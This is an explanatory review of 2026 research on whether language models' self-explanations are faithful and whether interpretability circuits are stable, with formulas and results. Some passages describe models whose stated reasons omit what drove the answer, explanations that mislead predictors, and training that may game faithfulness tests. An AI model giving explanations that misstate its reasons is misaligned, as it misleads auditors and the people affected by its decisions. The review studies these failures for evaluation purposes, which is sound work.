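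The same prompt can also produce different answers and explanations on different runs, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues point out in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026). Suppose a model blames the refused applicant's income in 80% of runs and her debt in the rest. Two runs with the same prompt then disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. If explanations from a reworded prompt also disagree with the original ones 32% of the time, the rewording has made no difference. A fair measure subtracts this background variation:

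instability = average D(E(x), E(x′)) − ½ [average D(E(x), E(x)) + average D(E(x′), E(x′))]

Here x′ is a rewording of x, D is the difference between what two explanations claim, and each average compares separate runs.

### Ratings that follow the wording

Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, tested whether models' self-reports change when the wording in their context changes but their situation doesn't. Four leading models of late 2025 (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4) had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand. With each action, the model had to rate its own state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). It could also use a tool whose description offered relief from "elevated processing strain", but the tool only returned a message that a reset was complete.

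After a model used this tool, its next rating was 1.17 points lower on average, although none of the 200 runs completed the task. The drop ranged from 0.38 points for GPT-5.1 to 1.52 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A tool with a neutral description had a smaller effect on every model and none on Claude Opus 4.5. The relief-themed description produced the full drop even when the tool returned a plainer message. An instruction to ignore such language and rate only task progress did not suppress the effect in two of the four models.

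Timing may explain part of the drop. The description included an instruction to use the tool when strain was high, and an unusually high rating tends to be followed by a lower one. But timing alone can't explain why ratings stayed lower over the whole session than in runs with the neutral tool.

It is less clear that the ratings were false. Szeider kept the task fixed, but a message about a successful reset changes what the network computes next, and the ratings could have accurately reflected that change. Szeider accepts this possibility and concludes only that such ratings are poor evidence of how a task is going. The ratings also describe a state, not the reasons for an answer, so we can't infer from the result how much a stated reason for refusing a loan would shift.

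### How strong the change was

A test of consistency also needs to establish whether a change should have made a difference. Le, Kurniawan and Lau (2026), in *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength*, grade changes to a question or to a chain of thought from 0 to 3. A change at level 0 doesn't interfere with the original reasoning, and a change at level 3 clearly shifts support from one answer option to another. They then measure the flip rate at each level:

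FR(s) = share of changes at level s after which the model gives a different answer

A consistent model has a high FR(3) and a low FR(0). Le and colleagues used a language model to assign the levels, and its grades correlated with a person's at about 0.89. A standard measure of the distance in meaning between two texts barely correlated with the person's grades, because a large change in meaning can be irrelevant to the question.

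When they graded an existing collection of altered chains of thought, more than half of the alterations were at level 0 or 1. For most of the models that wrote the chains, fewer than 10% of the alterations were at level 3. A test that expects every alteration to change the answer would therefore often penalise a model for behaving sensibly.

Le and colleagues tested four small open models. Level-0 changes to the question often flipped more than 20% of answers, while level-0 changes to the chain of thought flipped almost none. On science questions, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model changed its answer after 84% of level-3 changes to the question but only 29% of level-3 changes to its own reasoning. Le and colleagues advise against comparing these two figures directly, and would compare models only on the same type of change. Even so, 29% is low if the reasoning led to the answer. Either the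 model noticed the planted mistakes, or its answer often didn't depend on its written reasoning.

The flips at level 0 are also ambiguous, because the judge graded each change by its effect on the reasoning the model had stated. A flip could mean that the model was sensitive to wording or that it relied on something it hadn't stated. The study compares the model's answers, not its explanations, before and after a change, so it measures reliability only indirectly.

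### Predicting a model from its explanation

Verifying a self-explanation means deriving a prediction from it that could turn out false. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, automate this with a second language model, the predictor. It sees, for example, a patient's record, the first model's diagnosis, and another real patient's record that differs in one or two features. It forecasts the first model's diagnosis for the other patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the normalised simulatability gain:

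NSG = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without)

where A is the predictor's accuracy. If the explanation raises accuracy from 75% to 82%, the gain is 0.07/0.25, or 28%, which means that the number of wrong forecasts fell by 28%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 7,000 pairs of cases about subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5% when averaged over five predictors. In absolute terms, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

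A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. Mayne and colleagues take this as a sign that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. A simpler possibility is that the same general tendencies shape both a model's answers and its explanations. For example, a model that generally treats chest pain as important will use it in diagnoses and mention it in explanations, even without access to how it reached a particular diagnosis. Either way, the explanation can help someone who only wants to predict the model.

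Some explanations also misled the predictors. Among the ten models with published figures, the share of cases in which all five predictors were wrong after seeing the explanation ranged from 5.8% to 15.1%. In one such case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue into four men and making it swerve into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it made the car swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly.

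These failures mostly didn't look like attempts to hide bias. In the income task, explanations were about 1.4 times as likely to be highly misleading when the two people differed in education, but no more likely when they differed in sex, race or age. Mayne and colleagues suggest that models have trouble describing how they use the most relevant features.

A refused applicant can't run this test, because it requires many queries to the model. An auditor can, but the gain is an average over thousands of explanations, so it doesn't show which ones are misleading. Giving one model's reasoning to another and checking whether they reach the same answer wouldn't help either. Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) found in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?* that shared reasoning makes models agree more, including on wrong answers.

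### Asking a model to change its own answer

A counterfactual self-explanation is easier to check. The model classifies a text, then edits it as little as possible to change its own classification, and then classifies the edited text afresh. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, define faithfulness as the share of edits that succeed:

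faithfulness = (1/N) × number of texts for which f(x′) ≠ f(x)

The tests covered ten Llama and Qwen models, from about 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, using film reviews and pairs of sentences in which the model judges how one relates to the other. Faithfulness rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which amounts to a rise of about 74 points, so the trend can't continue much beyond the largest models tested.

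The prompt also affected the results. When the researchers told the model to identify the key evidence before editing, its edits were smaller and fell more often on words that people had marked as important, but fewer of them changed the model's answer. The explanations therefore looked better to a human reader but described the model less accurately.

A high success rate isn't strong evidence of self-knowledge, especially for film reviews. Changing "terrible" to "wonderful" would flip the answer of almost any competent classifier, so a larger model may succeed because it writes a better opposite review. Testing whether one model's edits flip another model's answer as often as its own would be a useful control. Without it, the 12-point trend may partly reflect writing ability.

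### Why positive and negative results can both be right

Earlier studies were less encouraging. Le et al. cite work by Turpin et al. and Matton et al. in which social biases influenced models' answers but the explanations gave other reasons. Szeider cites a 2024 study by Madsen et al. that found low faithfulness across models.

These findings don't contradict the gains that Mayne and colleagues measured, because an explanation can be useful on average and still omit something important. Suppose a model's letters accurately describe how it uses income and debt but never mention race, and race changes the decision in 3% of the neighbouring cases. The omission would lower a predictor's accuracy by at most three percentage points, so the letters could still score well. The test also covers only features that vary in its data. Older tests often plant a hint in the prompt, such as a user's preferred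 answer, and check whether the model's explanation mentions using it. A set of medical records contains no such hints, so a model's reliance on them wouldn't lower its score there.

Mayne and colleagues object to the older tests because better models are misled by fewer planted hints and make fewer reasoning errors, so those tests have less and less to detect. That is a good reason to add a prediction test, but not to stop testing for specific omissions.

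The two recent studies are also roughly consistent on the effect of model size. Very small models explain themselves poorly, and beyond some modest level of ability, extra size seems to help little. In the test by Mayne and colleagues, gains rose steadily with size among the Qwen 3 models and tended to rise among the Gemma 3 models, but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models.

### Do the tests suit self-explanations?

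Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. A single run is weak evidence when a model's answers vary between runs. Removing a comma can change the answer, so two inputs that look alike to a person may not be alike for the model. Deleting words is also unreliable, because the model may fall back on what it learned in training and still predict a text's sentiment after every word that expresses sentiment is deleted, or it may refuse to answer.

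The last point is weaker than it looks, because if a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, the explanation may well be wrong, as Herrewijnen and colleagues acknowledge. Their other criticisms apply more to older tests than to the one by Mayne and colleagues, which used real cases instead of damaged text and reached the same conclusion with differently worded prompts. However, Mayne and colleagues collected only one answer per case. Random variation between runs would make some answers impossible to predict, so even a perfect explanation might score below 100%.

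Herrewijnen and colleagues would like researchers to also judge self-explanations by whether they help people make better decisions. They accept that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so researchers would still need to test faithfulness.

### Training on a faithfulness score

A developer can train a model to score well on a faithfulness test. If the model then passes without describing itself more accurately, the test is no longer reliable. One way to check for this is to train the model on one test and evaluate it on another.

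Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, trained two models of 8 billion parameters with a simple reward. They inserted a word or phrase into a question and checked whether it changed the model's answer (I) and whether the explanation mentioned it (M):

reward = 1 if M = I, and 0 otherwise

For example, inserting "secretly" into a story about someone who stays late to finish a colleague's report might change the answer about their motive from kindness to taking credit. The explanation should mention "secretly" if it changed the answer and leave it out otherwise. Half of the insertions in the data changed the answer, so a model that always mentioned the insertion, or never did, would be right only half the time.

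Cheah and colleagues measured success by the correlation between whether inserted text influenced a model's answer and whether the model's explanation mentioned it. For random words, the correlation rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. For phrases such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", it reached 0.664 and 0.607. It also stayed high on some question sets the models had not trained on. If errors fall evenly on both sides, a correlation of 0.664 means that the explanation is right about whether the phrase had an influence 83% of the time.

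The models had mostly learned to disclose the kind of insertion they were trained on, and the improvement barely carried over to the other kind. The Llama model trained on random words scored 0.178 on the teacher's opinion, equivalent to being right 59% of the time. Qwen showed no transfer from random words to the teacher's opinion, and neither model showed any in the other direction.

Even the gains on the trained task are uncertain. Cheah and colleagues used the untrained model's answers to determine which insertions mattered. Training can change those answers, which they warn may account for part of the improvement. They also report the same two scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for a separate experiment in which the models only had to predict whether a phrase would change their answer, so one pair may be a copying error.

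Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, compared more tests. Four of them edit a chain of thought and measure how far the probability of the original answer falls:

- cutting the reasoning short
- adding a mistake
- replacing the reasoning with meaningless symbols
- paraphrasing it

If the model relies on its reasoning, the first three edits should affect the answer and the paraphrase should not. Another test alters the model's weights to remove the knowledge behind one reasoning step, then checks whether the answer changes. Sun and colleagues sampled several chains of thought for each question, scored them on one test, and trained the model towards the highest-scoring chain.

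Training on one of the four editing tests improved the score on another in 96 of 144 comparisons, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for a developer to count on. Training on added mistakes worsened the paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases. A likely reason is that the added-mistakes test rewards a model for reacting to changes in its reasoning, while the paraphrasing test rewards it for ignoring them. Le and colleagues separate these two demands with FR(3) and FR(0).

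Gains transferred more consistently when training used the test that removes knowledge. Scores improved in 47 of 55 comparisons, which covered the four editing tests and one that checks whether the same input words drive both the answer and the reasoning. This makes removing knowledge a better test to train on, but the gains were small. They averaged 0.020 across all the tests for the better training method, on scores that mostly run from −1 to 1. Sun and colleagues also point out that nobody has a true measure of faithfulness to compare these tests with, so the explanations could still be wrong even if they improved on every test.

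Auditors can use the weak transfer. If a developer has trained a model to disclose one kind of influence, testing it with another kind can show how narrow the training was, provided the developer doesn't know which test to expect. Neither study tested a model deliberately trained to give misleading explanations, so they don't establish how resilient self-explanations are.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

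A circuit doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. The components of a language model, such as the attention heads that move information between words, pass numbers to one another along thousands of connections. To find the circuit for a task, researchers collect prompts that require it. One standard task is to complete a sentence such as "When Ann and Tom reached the station, Tom handed a ticket to" with the right name. They pair each prompt with an altered version that calls for a different answer. They then run the model on the original prompt, replace the value on one connection with its value from the altered prompt, and record how the output changes:

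S(e, x, x_alt) = Y(x, M_e(x_alt)) − Y(x, M_e(x))

Y is the output, for example the model's preference for "Ann" over "Tom", and M_e is the value that connection e carries. If the preference drops from 3.0 to 1.8, the connection's score is −1.2. The researchers average these scores over all the prompts and keep the connections with the largest effects. Exact scores require separate runs for every connection and prompt, so most methods estimate them from gradients.

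To see whether the circuit does the job alone, researchers disable the rest of the model and count disagreements:

circuit error = share of prompts for which the circuit and the full model give different answers

### Different circuits from the same data

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a circuit depends on the choice of prompts. They used three standard language tasks and tested GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about ten times as many weights. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original, with repeats allowed, and searched for a circuit in each. They also tried new prompts of the same kind and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in either.

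| Change to the dataset | Average overlap | Average circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts of the same kind | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an overlap of 0.561 share 72% of their connections, so the overlap is a less serious problem than the error. If a circuit's output differs from the model's on 44% of prompts, the circuit isn't a good explanation of the model, however stable it is.

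Some of the error may come from circuits that are too small. For the two-name task, the circuits in one Llama model had 3 to 12 connections and errors of about 70% or more. When other researchers kept 30% of GPT-2 Small's connections for the same task, the circuit answered every test prompt correctly.

The instability starts with the scores used to select connections. On single prompts in GPT-2 Small, the exact score of a connection typically varied by about half its average value, and the gradient-based estimates often varied by more than their average. Small differences in the averages can then determine which connections are included in the circuit. Circuits were less stable in the Llama models than in GPT-2 Small. This suggests that instability increases with model size, but two sizes are too few to show a trend, and both are tiny by current standards.

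The researcher's choices can affect a circuit even more than the prompts do. In a task where the model must give a later year than the one in the prompt, two sets of settings produced circuits of 10 and 28 connections in the same Llama model. Their reported overlap of 0.086 means that they shared only three connections, yet they had nearly the same error, at 20% and 19%. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit varies under resampling, and tentatively suggest a minimum overlap of 0.8 for calling it stable.

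### When several circuits are right

More data would reduce the variation that comes from small samples, but it might never single out one circuit. Researchers call a circuit non-identifiable if even unlimited data couldn't distinguish it from its rivals. The max function shows how this can happen, since there are two ways to compute it:

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) = x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

Suppose a network computes the larger of two positive numbers both ways and outputs the larger of the two results. Disabling either half doesn't change the output, because the other half still gives the right answer. Each half is therefore a circuit with zero error, and testing more inputs could not show that only one of them is the real mechanism. The refused loan was similarly ambiguous, since either income or debt was enough to explain it.

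In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for this ambiguity in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough for the researchers to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Different algorithms also matched the same network when the researchers intervened on its internal values. These results show that the usual criteria don't guarantee a unique explanation, but they don't show how often large language models have competing explanations. The later resampling study notes that non-identifiability would produce unstable circuits, but that noise in the estimates could also produce them.

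A researcher can still correctly claim to have found a circuit that is enough to perform a task. The stronger claim that the model uses this circuit to perform the task requires ruling out the alternatives.

### Certified Circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, adapt randomised smoothing, the noise-and-voting method they had used for image explanations, to make circuits more stable. Instead of adding noise to an image, they randomly delete examples from the dataset:

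1. Delete each example with probability p, and search for a circuit using the rest.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times.
3. Certify a component as part of the circuit if it appears in more than a share τ of the results, after allowing for sampling error.
4. Certify it as outside the circuit if it is absent from more than a share τ.
5. Otherwise abstain, and leave the component out.

The guarantee covers a limited number of edits to the dataset, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example. Suppose someone edits r examples. With probability pʳ, the random deletion removes all of them, and the search then sees exactly the same data as before. The edits can therefore change a component's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share above τ stays above one half as long as τ − (1 − pʳ) is at least ½, which gives the certified radius:

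r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

The image experiments used p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, for which the formula gives a radius of 1.17, so the guarantee covers any single edit, including a deliberate one, but not the replacement of two examples. Resampling a dataset of 100 examples, as in the variance study, replaces about 37 of them with duplicates. Anani and colleagues reached radii of up to 59 with larger datasets, but by the formula this requires deleting nearly 99% of the examples in every round.

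As with the certificates for image explanations, a certified result can still become an abstention, contrary to the theorem. Suppose a component appears in 96% of the results, and someone adds a photograph that makes the search drop the component whenever the photograph is present. The component's share falls to 0.6 × 96%, or about 58%, so the method abstains and the component disappears from the circuit.

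Anani and colleagues tested image classifiers and GPT-2 Small. They compared certified circuits with circuits found by the same search methods without voting, each at the size that gave the highest accuracy. A circuit's size is the share of the network's components or connections that it includes.

| Network and test | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, ordinary photographs | 78% accurate | 83%, size 70% | 95%, size 34% |
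| ResNet-101, unusually hard photographs | 7% | 60%, size 40% | 94%, size 34% |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing the right name | 100% | 100%, size 30% | 100%, size 13% |
| GPT-2 Small, choosing a later year | 100% | 100%, size 4% | 100%, size 1% |

The clearest improvement was on GPT-2, where the certified circuits matched the full model's accuracy with less than half as many connections. This comparison may somewhat overstate the improvement, since Anani and colleagues chose the best certification settings separately for each language task. The procedure takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search because it reuses earlier calculations.

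The image results are harder to interpret because each class has its own circuit, whose accuracy is tested only on photographs of that class. A "crocodile" circuit that output "crocodile" for every picture would score 100%. On the hard photographs, the full network was right 7% of the time and the certified circuits 94%, so their outputs must have differed on at least 87% of the pictures. A faithful circuit would have reproduced the network's mistakes, so these circuits don't explain what the full network did with those photographs. They may still have isolated useful features of each class, as the pictures that activate their components suggest. For digital watches, the method kept components that respond to watch faces and abstained on many that respond to hands and wrists.

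Certification doesn't resolve non-identifiability either. If a network contains two equally good circuits and the search always returns the same one, every vote will go to that circuit. Anani and colleagues describe a complementary approach by Hadad and others, which uses a neural network verifier to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input. This approach depends on exact verifiers, which has so far restricted it to small image models.
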